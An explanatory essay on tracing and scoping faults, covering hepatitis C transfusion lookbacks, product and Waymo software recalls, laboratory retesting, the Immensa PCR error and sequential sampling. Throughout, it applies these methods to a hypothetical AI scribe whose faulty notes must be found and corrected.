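When a regular blood donor tests positive for a virus, patients have usually already received some of the donor's earlier blood. *Lookback* is the search for those patients. The best-documented searches concern hepatitis C, a virus that can stay in the body for decades without symptoms before causing severe liver damage. England began testing every donation for hepatitis C in September 1991. From 1995, its blood service tried to trace patients who had received blood from donors who later tested positive.

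### From one donor to many recipients

A blood center starts by looking up the infected donor's previous donations. It will normally have split each one into components, such as red cells, platelets and plasma, which may have gone to different hospitals. Each hospital then searches its transfusion records for the patient who received the component. Finally, someone has to find out whether the patient is still alive, explain what happened and offer a test.

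*Hepatitis C in blood transfusion recipients identified at the Oxford Blood Centre* reports the count at each step of a lookback. Ninety-five donors had given blood that became 399 components. The center sent hospitals a questionnaire about each component and got 392 back, which identified 290 recipients. Of these, 177 had died. The center traced and tested 104 of the 113 survivors, and 55 of them had signs of past or current infection.

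A search can also start with a patient. *Hepatitis C Lookback in Canada* (Goldman and Long, 2000) describes *traceback* investigations, which work backward from a patient who may have caught the virus from a transfusion to the donors. If one of the donors tests positive, the blood service then traces that donor's other recipients. The clinics with the AI scribe must also work backward first. A patient's complaint led them to one faulty note, and they must find its cause before they can trace the other notes with that cause.

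### The window period and how far back to go

A test may miss a recent infection even though the virus is already in the donor's blood. FDA's *Current Good Manufacturing Practice for Blood and Blood Components* (2007), the US drug regulator's main rule on hepatitis C lookback, calls this interval a "window" period. Because of it, a donor's last negative test doesn't prove that the blood was safe that day.

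US rules require blood centers to trace an infected donor's donations back to 12 months before the donor's last negative test. The text in force as of August 2026 is in eCFR's *Testing Requirements for Relevant Transfusion-Transmitted Infections*, sections 610.46 for HIV and 610.47 for hepatitis C. Suppose a donor gives blood in February 2024, September 2024 and March 2025, testing negative each time, then tests positive for antibodies in January 2026. The blood center counts back 12 months from March 2025, so it traces the September and March donations but not the February one.

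The lookback period is shorter when the evidence suggests a very recent infection. If the January 2026 test detects the virus but no antibodies, the donor's body has probably not had time to make them. The center then counts back 12 months from the January test and traces only the March 2025 donation.

The blood center has three days after the positive test to search its records and ask hospitals to quarantine any unexpired components. It must send hospitals the result of further testing within 45 days. Hospitals then have 12 weeks to make reasonable attempts to notify recipients or their doctors. If a recipient has died, the HIV rule still requires notification, which can go to a relative, but the hepatitis C rule doesn't.

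FDA also states that a lookback is not a recall, since needing one doesn't mean the blood center made a mistake. An AI organization could take the same position on tracing, because staff who see it as an admission of negligence have a reason to put it off.

For AI outputs, an earlier clean check limits how far back to search only if it could have detected the fault. Suppose the clinics audited 100 notes in April for spelling and formatting. A note describing an examination that never happened would have passed, so the audit can't be used to tell whether the fault had begun by then.

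### The English lookback, stage by stage

*Probability of receiving testing in a national lookback program* (2002), written by the English blood service's lookback team, gives the fullest account of where a trace fails. It follows 9,222 components from eight blood centers, which handled about 80% of the components in the program. Of these 9,222, 2,535 had been discarded or sent to a plasma-processing plant or a laboratory. The other 6,687 were believed to have gone to patients.

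| Outcome | Components | Share of the 6,687 |
|---|---|---|
| Fate unknown | 2,101 | 31% |
| Transfused, but recipient not identified | 154 | 2% |
| Recipient identified, but dead | 2,717 | 41% |
| Recipient identified and not known to be dead, but not tested | 648 | 10% |
| Recipient tested | 1,067 | 16% |

The tests found 559 infections, or about one for every 12 components.

The odds that the records didn't show what happened to a component were 26.5 times as high for donations before 1980 as for those from 1990 onward. The deaths mostly reflected how ill transfusion patients tend to be. Of the recipients whose year of death the blood service knew, 47% died in the same calendar year as their transfusion. Among recipients not known to be dead, the median age at transfusion was 65 for those who were not tested and 44 for those who were. Some of the untested recipients could not be traced,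 and a doctor had judged testing unsuitable for others, but the data don't separate the two groups.

A program with less money could have found most of the same infections by concentrating on recipients under 70 at the time of tracing, who made up 52% of all recipients but 77% of the infections found. This rule favors people who can be reached and are likely to be tested, so it doesn't measure where the infections were.

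Other accounts of the program give slightly different totals. In *The contribution of transfusion to HCV infection in England*, Soldan, Ramsay and colleagues (2002) count people rather than components, which gives 4,424 identified recipients instead of 4,432 because eight people received two components each. Of these recipients, 2,711 had died, 651 were not tested and 1,062 were tested. They also list 2,119 components of unknown fate instead of 2,101. The difference is probably the 18 components that were returned to the blood center and probably discarded, according to Robinson's *Probability of not receiving testing in a national lookback programme*, an earlier draft of the blood service's paper.

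The reported number of infections also varies. Soldan and colleagues report 677, because they include people tested through the other blood centers and eight people known to be infected who had died. In Hansard (2002), the record of the UK Parliament, a minister gives 669, which matches Soldan and colleagues' total without those eight. An AI investigation can have the same problem if one team counts faulty notes and another counts patients.

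### Why most infections stayed outside the search

Soldan and colleagues went on to estimate how many infections the program had missed. For each component that dropped out, they assumed that the rest of the chain would have gone as it did for the components they could follow. Of the components with a known fate, 65% had gone into a patient, and 55% of tested recipients were infected. Scaled up to all of England, there were 2,649 components of unknown fate, so these caused an estimated

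2,649 × 0.65 × 0.55 ≈ 950 infections.

Similar calculations for recipients who had died, were never identified or had no test bring the total to 3,373.

A larger number of infections came from donors the program never identified. A search began only if a donor gave blood again after September 1991 and tested positive, so the program missed donors who had stopped before then. To estimate how many people these donors had infected, Soldan and colleagues applied the share of donations that tested positive in the first four months of screening, 0.066%, to the 25.9 million donations collected from January 1980 to August 1991. This gives about 17,000 positive donations. They then subtracted the components already in the program and estimated that the rest had infected 9,455 people.

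| Infections from transfusions, 1980–1991 | Estimate | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Found by the lookback | 677 | 5% |
| From components in the lookback, but not found | 3,373 | 25% |
| From components that never entered the lookback | 9,455 | 70% |

(A flowchart in the published paper gives the last two shares as 22% and 73%. Those percentages fit the numbers in a draft, *Transfusion Transmission of HCV Infection prior to Anti-HCV Testing of Blood Donations* (2001), and seem to have survived by mistake.)

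Even with perfect hospital records and no deaths, the lookback could have found at most 30% of the infections. It found about 13% of the infections among people still alive in 1995.

The 70% depends on Soldan and colleagues' estimate that 27% of the traced components came from donations made before the donor caught the virus. If all the traced components had been positive instead, fewer positive components would have gone untraced. Infections from untraced components would then fall to 6,034 and the overall total to about 10,100, but untraced components would still account for 60% of infections.

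Canada's program had the same weakness. Goldman and Long report an estimate that tracing from donors would find 15% to 20% of surviving infected recipients there.

A Swedish analysis has since shown that using a different trigger can find more people. It looked for patients transfused before 1992 with blood from donors later diagnosed with hepatitis C (Medical Xpress, 2020). Any doctor can make that diagnosis, so the method doesn't depend on the donor returning to give blood. It identified 1,180 high-risk transfused patients who were still alive and undiagnosed at the end of 2017.

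### Targeted and general lookback

The searches described so far are *targeted*, because they start from known infected donors. Canada tried both targeted lookback and *general* lookback, which contacts everyone who had a transfusion during the risky period, whoever the donor was.

By January 2000, Canada's targeted lookback had tested 1,422 recipients, and 954 (67%) were positive. For its general lookback, British Columbia wrote to surviving patients who had received blood between January 1985 and June 1990. It tested 38,960 people, and 1,948 (5.0%) were positive. The targeted search needed about 1.5 tests to find each infected person and the general search needed 20, but the general search in that one province found about twice as many infected people as the targeted search had found in the whole country.

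Some of the people found by the general search had probably caught the virus some other way than from a transfusion. Goldman and Long note that the infection rate in such searches was about twice that of the general population. If transfusion patients otherwise resembled everyone else, around half of those who tested positive would have been infected anyway. An estimate of the harm from transfusions should exclude these infections, even though the patients need treatment whatever the source. Likewise, if the clinics reread every note, they should exclude from the scribe's failure rate any examination that a doctor pasted in.

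Costs varied widely. British Columbia spent about $667 for each person who tested positive, not counting doctor visits. Prince Edward Island, a much smaller province, spent around $15,000 for each newly diagnosed case. Part of the gap exists because British Columbia's figure includes people who already knew they were infected. *A review of general hepatitis C virus lookbacks in Canada* (2004), which covers seven such programs, found that only 42% to 58% of cases were new diagnoses. At those rates, British Columbia's cost per new diagnosis would have been roughly $1,150 to $1,600.

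England eventually turned to a general approach as well. The Infected Blood Inquiry (2022) published an estimate that transfusions had infected 26,800 people across the UK with hepatitis C between 1970 and 1991, with a range of 21,300 to 38,800. About 2,700 people with chronic infections were still alive at the end of 2019. More than 30 years after screening began, NHS England's *New GP drive to find undiagnosed infected blood patients* (2025) announced that GP practices would ask new patients whether they had a transfusion before 1996 and offer a hepatitis C test to those who had. The question should reach about 400,000 people a year.

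### Whether a low-yield search is worth doing

US officials were slow to recommend notifying recipients. In December 1993, an FDA advisory committee voted unanimously to quarantine earlier donations from infected donors but only marginally supported notifying patients who had already received them, because members doubted that notification would benefit public health. FDA left notification out of its 1996 recommendations for the same reason. After a federal committee discussed improvements in testing and treatment in 1997, FDA recommended notification in 1998, and the 2007 rule required it.

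Critics argue that lookback does little to control the disease. Goldman and Long call lookback alone an ineffective public health strategy, because transfusions before 1990 accounted for less than 10% of existing infections in North America and Europe. About half the infected people found by Canada's targeted search already knew their status. A general search also has to alarm many healthy people. In British Columbia, about 37,000 people were tested for hepatitis C and turned out not to be infected.

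The main reason to notify people is that those infected can act on the information. According to *The Infected blood inquiry*, a summary of the inquiry's findings by the patient charity the Hepatitis C Trust, people who were not told of their infection lost the chance to manage their illness and avoid passing it on. That loss is serious for each person even if transfusions cause only a small share of all infections.

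I would not treat these as two answers to the same question.

An organization can reasonably limit how widely it searches because of the cost, but that cost doesn't justify not telling people it has already identified. By then it has paid for the search and only has to send a letter or make a call.

The argument for ending a search is stronger when the earlier items have already passed a reliable test. *Recent Canadian experience with targeted hepatitis C virus lookback* (2006) reviewed searches from 1999 to 2005. Four recipients of blood that had passed one of the improved antibody tests were positive. Two of them had tested positive before the transfusion, and a third had probably caught the virus from older transfusions. The fourth recipient's donor had later given blood that went to five other people, all of whom tested negative, so the donor's earlier blood was probably safe too. The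 study concludes that the yield of these searches was likely zero and calls for a reassessment of the legal requirement, though the US requirement remains in force.

### The same chain for AI outputs

If the clinics establish that the June update caused the scribe to document examinations that never happened, they can build a chain like the blood service's, provided they have a record connecting each step to the next.

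| Transfusion | AI scribe | Record needed to reach the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Infected donor | The June update | The software version that drafted each note |
| Earlier donations | Notes drafted after the update | A log of where each note's text went |
| Components sent to hospitals | Referral letters, prescriptions and insurance forms that used a note | The patient and recipient of each document |
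| Patients who received the blood | Patients whose care or insurance relied on the false examination | Current contact details |

Small gaps in the records compound. If each of the four records is complete for 90% of cases, and the gaps are independent, the clinics will reach about 66% of the people affected (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). If each is 70% complete, they will reach about 24%.

Tracing may first fail at the vendor. If the vendor updates the scribe without recording which version drafted each note, the clinics can separate exposed notes from unexposed ones only by date. A gradual rollout would make even the date unreliable, and the clinics would have to treat every note from the rollout period as exposed.

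Copied text is harder to trace. A doctor may paste two sentences from a note into a referral letter, and the hospital that receives the letter may use another AI tool to summarize it. The clinics can search their own files for the pasted sentences, but they can't search the hospital's, and the summary may use different words. The English lookback had a similar gap between organizations. Blood centers reported transferring 48 components to another center, but no other center in the national data reported receiving them.

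Missing records are also more serious for text than for blood, because the same text can be used many times. A blood component normally goes to one patient, so the 2,101 English components whose fate is unknown could have directly infected at most about 2,101 people. A faulty note can be copied into any number of documents, and correcting the original leaves the copies unchanged. Some uses leave no document at all, such as when a doctor reads that a rash looked harmless on examination and decides not to see the patient in person.

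The clinics can use Soldan and colleagues' method to estimate some of what they can't trace. Suppose they find 280 faulty notes, can trace the later use of 200, and learn that 30 of those (15%) were used in a referral letter. At the same rate, about 12 of the other 80 would have been too. That figure could easily be too low, since a note may be untraceable because someone sent it outside the clinics' systems. The components that the English blood service could trace weren't a random sample either, because the records were least complete for the oldest donations.

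For the 5,000 notes whose transcripts are gone, the clinics could try a general lookback and ask patients to read their own notes, since they may remember whether a note matches the call. If 4% of those notes were faulty, about 200 of the 5,000 letters would go to patients with a faulty note. But all of those notes date from before the June update, so if the update caused the fault, none of these patients would need a letter.

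## Product recalls and laboratory retesting: fixing the lot and the start date

Whether those 5,000 patients need a letter depends on when the fault began and which notes it could have affected. A manufacturer has to answer the same questions before a recall, because shops need to know which lot numbers to take off the shelves. A clinical laboratory has to answer them when it finds that an analyzer has been giving wrong results, some of which doctors have already used.

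### How a US recall gets its scope

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees US recalls of food, drugs and medical devices. Firms carry out most of them voluntarily, under part 7 of title 21 of the federal regulations. The process includes a health hazard evaluation, which covers how serious the hazard is, how likely it is to occur and what its immediate and long-range consequences would be (FindLaw, *Health hazard evaluation and recall classification*).

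FDA then assigns the recall a class. Class I means the product has a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death. Class II means it may cause temporary or reversible harm, or has a remote chance of causing serious harm. Class III means it is unlikely to cause harm. The class is based on severity and does not indicate how many units are defective. Similarly, a single note with an invented examination that led to a dangerous prescription would deserve an urgent response even if every other note were correct.

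The firm also chooses the *depth* of the recall, or how far down the distribution chain it extends. The rule on recall strategy, reproduced by FindLaw, gives three levels: wholesalers, retailers, and consumers or users. The choice depends on the hazard and how widely the firm has distributed the product. A customer that has resold the product may have to run a *sub-recall*, which AFDO's *RRT Best Practices Manual* (2025), a guide for food safety officials, defines as notifying its own customers. For the AI scribe, a shallow recall would correct the clinics' records, and a deeper one would also reach patients and the hospitals that received referral letters.

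Deciding which lots to include is harder. FDA's *Product Recalls, Including Removals and Corrections* (2020) recommends that firms explain how the problem occurred, whether it affects every unit in the recalled lots or only some, and "why this problem affects only those products/lots". It also recommends a plan to expand the recall if more lots turn out to be affected.

Suppose a bakery finds a metal fragment in one packet of biscuits. If the fragment came in with a delivery of flour, the affected lots are those made with that flour. If it broke off a mixing blade, the affected lots are those mixed with that blade since someone last saw it intact, whatever flour they contain. In that case, the bakery could recall every packet made with the suspect flour and still leave most of the dangerous ones in shops. To test the flour explanation, it should check products from the same mixer that used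 different flour, because a fragment there would show that the recall needs to extend beyond the flour lots.

Recalling everything as a precaution also does harm. Many customers already receive hundreds of irrelevant recall notices a year, and sending more teaches them to ignore the next one. FDA advises firms to write only to customers who received the affected lots when their records make that possible.

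### Checking that the notice worked

After sending the notices, the firm carries out *effectiveness checks*. It contacts some of the *consignees* (the businesses or people that received the product) to confirm that they got the notice and acted on it. The rule sets five levels for these checks.

| Level | Share of consignees contacted |
|---|---|
| A | 100% |
| B | More than 10% but less than 100%, decided case by case |
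| C | 10% |
| D | 2% |
| E | None |

The lower levels provide little assurance when there are few consignees. If a firm has 500 consignees, a Level D check contacts 10. Even if the firm picks those 10 at random and finds that all of them have acted, as many as 128 of the 500 could have done nothing, at 95% confidence. If a Level C check of 50 also finds that all have acted, the figure falls to 27.

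Firms also report how many consignees they notified, how many responded and how many did not, according to the text of the status-report rule on CustomsMobile. An organization correcting AI outputs could keep the same counts, since some recipients may never open the email telling them about the correction. But an effectiveness check only covers the lots that the firm decided to recall, so even a perfect Level A check won't reveal that the firm chose the wrong lots.

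### When every copy has the defect

Physical units in the same lot can differ. For example, one packet may contain metal when the next doesn't, so the manufacturer can estimate what share of the lot is defective. Copies of the same software version are normally identical, so if one has a defect, they all do. But copies vary in whether they encounter the conditions that trigger it.

A defect can be present in every recalled car without causing a failure every time. In December 2025, the robotaxi company Waymo recalled software that could make its self-driving cars drive past stopped school buses. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo's filing with the US road safety regulator NHTSA, covers 3,067 vehicles and estimates that 100% have the defect. Waymo knew of 12 police citations related to the behavior, all between September 25 and November 14.

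The 100% figure is the share of vehicles exposed to the fault. The failure rate would be the share of encounters with stopped school buses in which a car drove on, but the filing doesn't give the number of encounters. Mileage is a poor substitute because most of the miles involved no school bus. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, according to an October 2025 notice from NHTSA, which works out to roughly one citation per 1.5 million miles over the nine weeks from mid-September.

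The same distinction applies to the scribe. If the June update introduced the fault, every note drafted with it is exposed, but perhaps only 4% describe an examination that never happened.

### How Waymo chose the start version

Waymo set the start of the recall at the software release that introduced the fault. Its cars already had a feature that moved them out of the way when they were blocking a bus or other priority vehicle. The release of August 20, 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that change, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus and make it drive on. The recall covers software from that release up to, but not including, the release of November 5.

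The first known incident came more than a month after the release date, partly because most cars did not get the August release until mid-September. On September 22, a car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus and then continued before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Waymo's monitoring detected the event, but engineers only identified the behavior in October, while analyzing a rise in such incidents. If Waymo had started the recall period at the first known incident, it would have left out cars that had been running the defective software for weeks.

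An investigator can misread an AI vendor's records in the same way. The investigator needs both the release date, which is the earliest the fault could have reached anyone, and the date each customer received the release, which is the start date for that customer. When several faults overlap, as they did in Anthropic's service in 2025, each needs its own start date.

### When the fix is the wrong boundary

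An affected period is usually taken to end on the date of the fix, which assumes that the fix worked. Waymo installed its school bus update between November 5 and November 17, 2025. The Austin school district wrote in a letter published by NHTSA that it had recorded 19 violations since the start of the school year, five of them after Waymo assured it on November 5 that updates were in place. The count had reached 24 by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

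An incident after a fix may occur because the car has not yet received the update, which is possible for incidents up to November 17, because the update left part of the fault in place, or because a different fault produced the same behavior. The last of these seems to have happened on January 12, 2026. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by federal accident investigators, describes a Waymo car that stopped for a school bus in Austin and sent a remote human agent a question about whether the bus had active signals. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out.

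A lot defined by the August software change would exclude that incident, because the car stopped and a person gave the wrong answer, though the danger to the children boarding the bus was the same. An investigator has to include such incidents to measure how often the cars pass school buses, but separate them to judge whether the update worked. This difference in what to count may partly explain why Waymo's 12 citations and the district's 19 violations differ. Waymo counted only citations it had linked to the recalled behavior, while the district counted every violation it recorded.

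NHTSA was still examining the fix a year later. In November 2026 it opened a review of 2,895 vehicles because most of the incidents had occurred after the update was supposedly complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had received no school bus citations since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026). That is some evidence of improvement, but those months include the summer holidays, and a citation depends on someone recording the violation and the police acting on it.

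### A recall that had to be widened

Waymo also had to repeat a recall because its cars kept driving into closed freeway lanes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 cases in April and May 2026 in which cars entered freeway construction zones. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles with Waymo's fifth-generation driving system. Waymo restricted freeway driving, began installing new software on June 16 and started returning cars to freeways on June 25.

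The problem came back in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. The new recall covers 4,488 vehicles across the fifth- and sixth-generation systems, and Waymo has taken all its cars off freeways for now.

The mistake was assuming that a car with the June software no longer belonged to the affected lot. The larger vehicle count in November is weaker evidence of a mistake. The fleet was growing, and the June recall covered only cars able to drive on freeways without a driver, so some of the added vehicles may not have been in service, or may not have had that ability, in June.

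In its July construction-zone filing with NHTSA, Waymo attributed the incidents to cars that gave too much priority to avoiding other dangers on the freeway, failed to recognize the construction zone, or did both. These are different faults, and fixing one could leave the other. Unlike the school bus filing, this one didn't trace the problem to a specific change in a specific release, so Waymo gave no start version for the recall, and its production dates go back to March 2022.

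Waymo took the same approach to flooded roads. After a single incident on April 20, 2026, it restricted where its cars could drive that day and then recalled all 3,791 driverless vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). If the investigator can't say when a software fault began, the safe choice is to include every version that might have it.

A quiet period after a fix can also be weak evidence that the fix worked. Waymo's April and May construction-zone cases occurred on three separate days within 38 days, or about one incident day every 13 days. If incident days come independently at that average rate, the chance of none in t days is e^(−t/13), which falls to 5% after about 39 days. So Waymo would have needed over five weeks of normal freeway driving without an incident to show that the rate had fallen, and even that wouldn't prove that the fault was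 gone.

### Bracketing a fault between two checks

A clinical laboratory usually has better evidence of when a fault began than a carmaker does, because it tests its equipment on a schedule. Staff run a control sample with a known value through the analyzer. If the result is outside the accepted limits, they stop testing patients' samples and ask how long the analyzer has been wrong.

*Bracketing* means testing patients' samples between two control checks. If the check at 8 a.m. passed and the one at 4 p.m. failed, the fault probably began between them, and every result from those eight hours is in doubt. At 60 results an hour, that is 480 results. If the fault is equally likely to have begun at any time in the interval, an average of 240 results came after it started. Checking every two hours would cut these figures to 120 and 60.

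This assumes that the 8 a.m. check would have caught the fault. Control checks can miss small errors, especially errors that affect only some samples. Let M be the number of results between checks and d the chance that a check detects the fault when it is present. On average, the fault begins halfway through an interval, and it takes 1/d checks to find it. The average number of results produced after the fault begins and before a check catches it is then

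M × (1/d − 1/2).

With 480 results between checks, a laboratory produces an average of 240 results between the start of a fault and its detection if every check detects the fault, 720 if half do, and 2,160 if one in five does. When half the checks detect the fault, there is a 50% chance that it was already present at the last check that passed. To be at least 95% sure of reaching the start of the fault, the laboratory has to go back five intervals, or 2,400 results.

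The laboratory narrows down when the fault began by retesting stored patient samples on a repaired or different analyzer. Staff start with a batch from just before the failed check and compare the new results with the originals. If the results differ by more than the laboratory allows, staff retest the previous batch. They continue until they reach a batch whose results agree, which means the fault began between that batch and the one after it.

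For AI outputs, the stored input is the equivalent of a stored sample. The clinics can check each old note against the transcript of its call. Running the transcript through the scribe again would be a poor retest, because the vendor may have changed the scribe since then, and even the same version could word the note differently.

### Halving the interval

Going back one batch at a time is slow if the fault may have begun months ago. Suppose an investigator knows that the system worked on day 0 and was faulty on day 64. She can check day 32 first, then day 16 if day 32 was faulty or day 48 if it was clean. Each check halves the remaining interval, so she can find the first faulty day in six checks, while going back a day at a time could take up to 63.

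Halving the range of possible start dates works if the fault starts once and then persists. A clean day then means that all earlier days were clean, and a faulty day means that all later days are faulty. A software update that permanently breaks something fits this pattern, but a fault that occurs only when a server is overloaded does not.

Suppose the system was faulty on days 10 to 14, recovered, and became faulty again on day 40. The investigator checks days 32 (clean), 48 (faulty), 40 (faulty), 36 (clean), 38 (clean) and 39 (clean), in that order. She concludes that the fault began on day 40. Every check was correct and the results are consistent, but she has missed five bad days. Working backward one day at a time would have led to the same mistake, because she would have stopped at day 39.

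She can look for earlier episodes by checking random days from the period she has ruled out. She has already checked four of the 39 days before day 40, which leaves 35. She has to check 15 of those to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the five faulty days. That is far more than the original six checks, so it makes sense to look first for records of what might have caused an intermittent fault, such as server logs or changes that someone later reversed.

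If a fault grows gradually, halving finds roughly when it became common enough to detect, which can be well after it began.

### How many retests make a day clean

The examples so far assume that one check shows whether a day is faulty. If the fault affects only 5% of results, the investigator needs 59 clean retests from a large daily batch, the same number as in the auditor's sample for a 5% limit. A smaller batch needs fewer retests, but they make up a larger share of the batch.

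| Results in the day's batch | Faulty results at 5% | Retests needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 19 |
| 40 | 2 | 31 |
| 100 | 5 | 45 |
| 200 | 10 | 51 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 57 |
| Very large | 5% | 59 |

If all 59 retests are correct, the investigator can call the day clean in the sense that a fault affecting 5% of results would probably have shown up. A fault affecting 1% of results would still go undetected about 55% of the time.

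Fifty-nine retests a day are too few for a long search, because a mistake on any day checked can send the search in the wrong direction. In the 64-day example, halving requires checking six days. If the fault had begun on day 1, all six would be faulty, and the chance of wrongly calling at least one of them clean would be about 26%. To keep the total risk below 5%, the investigator can allow a sixth of that, 0.83%, for each day checked, which takes 94 retests for each day she calls clean. Faulty days need fewer retests, about 20 on average, because she can stop at the first error.

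Working backward one day at a time is even riskier. If the fault has lasted 30 days, the investigator has to recognize all 30 as faulty to reach its start. With up to 59 retests a day, she would stop too early about 77% of the time. She would need up to 125 retests a day to bring that risk below 5%.

The clinics' scribe drafts about 40 telephone notes a day. If the fault affected 5% of them, staff would have to check 31 of the 40 to call one day clean. If they grouped the notes by week instead, they would have to check 53 of about 280. That would date the fault only to the week, but would take about a quarter of the work of checking seven days separately.

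The June update may be a better starting point, since the clinics already suspect it. They could sample notes from just before and just after they received it. One faulty note from before the update would show that the update did not introduce the fault, provided the scribe rather than the doctor added the examination. If the earlier sample is clean and the later one contains several faults, the update becomes a much stronger candidate, and the clinics can use their remaining checks to look for earlier episodes.

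### Immensa: 39,000 missed infections

A failure at a Covid-19 testing laboratory in England in 2021 shows how an organization can estimate the size of a fault without retesting anything. Immensa, a private company, processed PCR tests for the government at its Wolverhampton laboratory. PCR tests detect the virus's genetic material, and people often took one to confirm a positive result from a lateral flow test, a quick home test.

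In September 2021, people in the South West of England and elsewhere began reporting positive lateral flow tests followed by negative PCR tests. Officials and scientists first looked for explanations outside the laboratory. The Week's *Why some PCR results were negative after a positive lateral flow test* reports that the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) ruled out a new variant and its chief medical adviser urged people to read the test instructions carefully. A scientist at Public Health Wales suggested that seasonal mucus might be affecting the results.

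UKHSA's *Final report of the Serious Untoward Incident investigation* records that officials declared a formal incident on September 22 but did not trace the problem to Immensa and suspend testing there until October 12. The laboratory's staff had set the wrong thresholds for how much virus counted as a positive result. UKHSA's head, Jenny Harries, said the laboratory's location and the geography and timing of the reports had exposed the error, according to *Health Security Agency to hold 'serious incident investigation'*.

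The national figures would hardly have revealed the errors. Health Business' *Errors at Wolverhampton testing lab led to incorrect reporting* notes that the false negatives made up only 0.3% of all the samples NHS Test and Trace tested during the period. But Immensa reported about 9,000 positives from 417,000 tests, or 2.2%, when UKHSA would have expected 52,000, or 12.5%. If the true rate was 12.5%, a random sample of 100 tests would include two or fewer positives only about once in 5,400 samples. The expected rate was uncertain, but comparing laboratories could have revealed a problem within days. UKHSA concluded that information available at the time would have led to earlier identification of the cause.

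The original estimate of the number of errors was the difference between the expected and reported positives:

52,000 − 9,000 = 43,000 incorrect negative results.

This is about 10% of the laboratory's tests but about 83% of the positives that UKHSA expected, and the second figure matters more to someone who was infected. An AI fault that affects only certain cases can also look minor as a share of all outputs. If the scribe invents examinations only when a patient mentions a rash, the clinics should report the failure rate for those calls as well as for all calls.

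UKHSA later revised the estimate to about 39,000. Each percentage point in the expected rate changes the estimate by about 4,170 cases, so lowering the rate from 12.5% to 11.5% would account for the revision if the numbers of tests and reported positives stayed the same. The expected rate was difficult to judge because Immensa often did surge testing, which meant testing people without symptoms in areas where cases were rising. The rising cases would raise the expected rate, but the lack of symptoms would lower it.

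The revised figure is also an excess over what UKHSA would have expected if other laboratories had processed the samples. Other laboratories miss some infections too, so the total number of infected people who received a negative result from Immensa could be higher. The investigation didn't cover Immensa's private tests, such as those for travel, so the estimate doesn't show whether they had the same problem.

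The start date also changed. Clinical Services Journal's *43,000 people may have been given a false negative PCR test result* gives the affected period as September 8 to October 12, while the final report starts it on September 2. Both give the figure of 43,000, so the change was probably a correction to the date and not a new count. September 2 was also the first day of Immensa's second government contract, so the affected period covers all the work under that contract up to its suspension, and there was no earlier period of good results under it to show when the fault began.

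The estimate of 39,000 wrong results came from subtracting one total from another, so it did not identify which of the roughly 408,000 negative tests were wrong. UKHSA discussed with Immensa whether it could reanalyze the stored test data, which was sensible because the thresholds were wrong but the underlying measurements may have been sound. Meanwhile, NHS Test and Trace contacted people who could still be infectious and advised them to take another test. For many of those tested in early September, the warning would have come too late to stop them infecting others.

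## Election audits: checking until the evidence is strong enough

The sample sizes so far apply only if the investigator chooses the number before checking any outputs. But a reviewer at the clinics is likely to check 100 notes, look at the result and then decide whether to check more. Statisticians call this *optional stopping*, and it can make the stated confidence wrong even if she draws every note at random and judges each one correctly.

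Election officials have the same problem after a vote. They want to stop early if the paper ballots clearly support the announced winner and keep counting if not. Their methods let them look at the evidence as often as they like.

### How repeated looks inflate the error

Suppose the scribe's true failure rate is exactly 3%. The reviewer plans to report a rate below 3% if she finds no faults in 100 notes. That report would be wrong, but she has only a 4.8% chance (0.97^100) of making it, so her 95% confidence is justified.

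Suppose that whenever she finds a fault, she calls the batch unlucky and draws another 100 notes. Each batch has the same 4.8% chance of being clean. The chance that at least one of k batches is clean is 1 − (1 − 0.048)^k, which is 22% for five batches and 52% for fifteen. After fifteen batches, she has checked 1,500 notes and probably seen about 45 faults, but she reports only the last 100 notes.

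Keeping all the results reduces the inflation but doesn't remove it. The auditor who extended a sample from 59 items to 93 and then 124 raised the risk from 5% to 9.3%. Two more extensions, to 153 and 181 items, would raise it to 11.7%. With unlimited items and extensions, the risk would approach 100%, because the observed rate fluctuates around the true rate and would eventually fall low enough to pass.

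One remedy is to fix the number of looks in advance and divide the risk among them. With five looks, the reviewer could allow a 1% risk at each, but even a clean first sample would then need 459 notes instead of 299 to support a limit of 1%. The other remedy is an *anytime-valid* test, whose guarantee holds however often she looks and whenever she stops.

### Wald's test on the clinics' notes

The statistician Abraham Wald developed the *sequential probability ratio test* during the Second World War, partly for inspecting military supplies. It compares two failure rates. Say the clinics want to rule out a rate of 1% or more and hope that the true rate is about 0.1%. They keep a running score that starts at 1. After each note, they multiply the score by the probability of that result at a 0.1% rate, divided by its probability at a 1% rate:

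- for a clean note, 0.999 / 0.99 = 1.0091
- for a faulty note, 0.001 / 0.01 = 0.1

When the score reaches 20, they stop and conclude that the rate is below 1%. The 20 comes from the 5% risk, since 1 / 0.05 = 20.

If every note is clean, the score is 19.995 after 331 notes and passes 20 at the 332nd. A faulty note divides the score by ten, and making up for it takes about 254 more clean notes, so with one fault the clinics need 586 clean notes.

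| Faulty notes found | Notes checked in a fixed plan that allows that many | Notes checked in Wald's test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 332 |
| 1 | 473 | 587 |
| 2 | 628 | 842 |
| 3 | 773 | 1,098 |

The fixed plan requires fewer notes in every row, but the clinics have to choose the row before they start. If they choose 299 notes and the true rate is 0.1%, they have a 26% chance of finding at least one fault and failing. With Wald's test they would finish at 332 notes 72% of the time and by 587 notes 90% of the time.

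In Wald's test, the clinics in effect bet about 90% of their score on each note being clean, whereas in the 299-note plan they bet all of it. Each clean note in the 299-note plan multiplies the score by 1 / 0.99, so the score reaches 20 sooner, but a single fault reduces it to zero and no number of clean notes can restore it.

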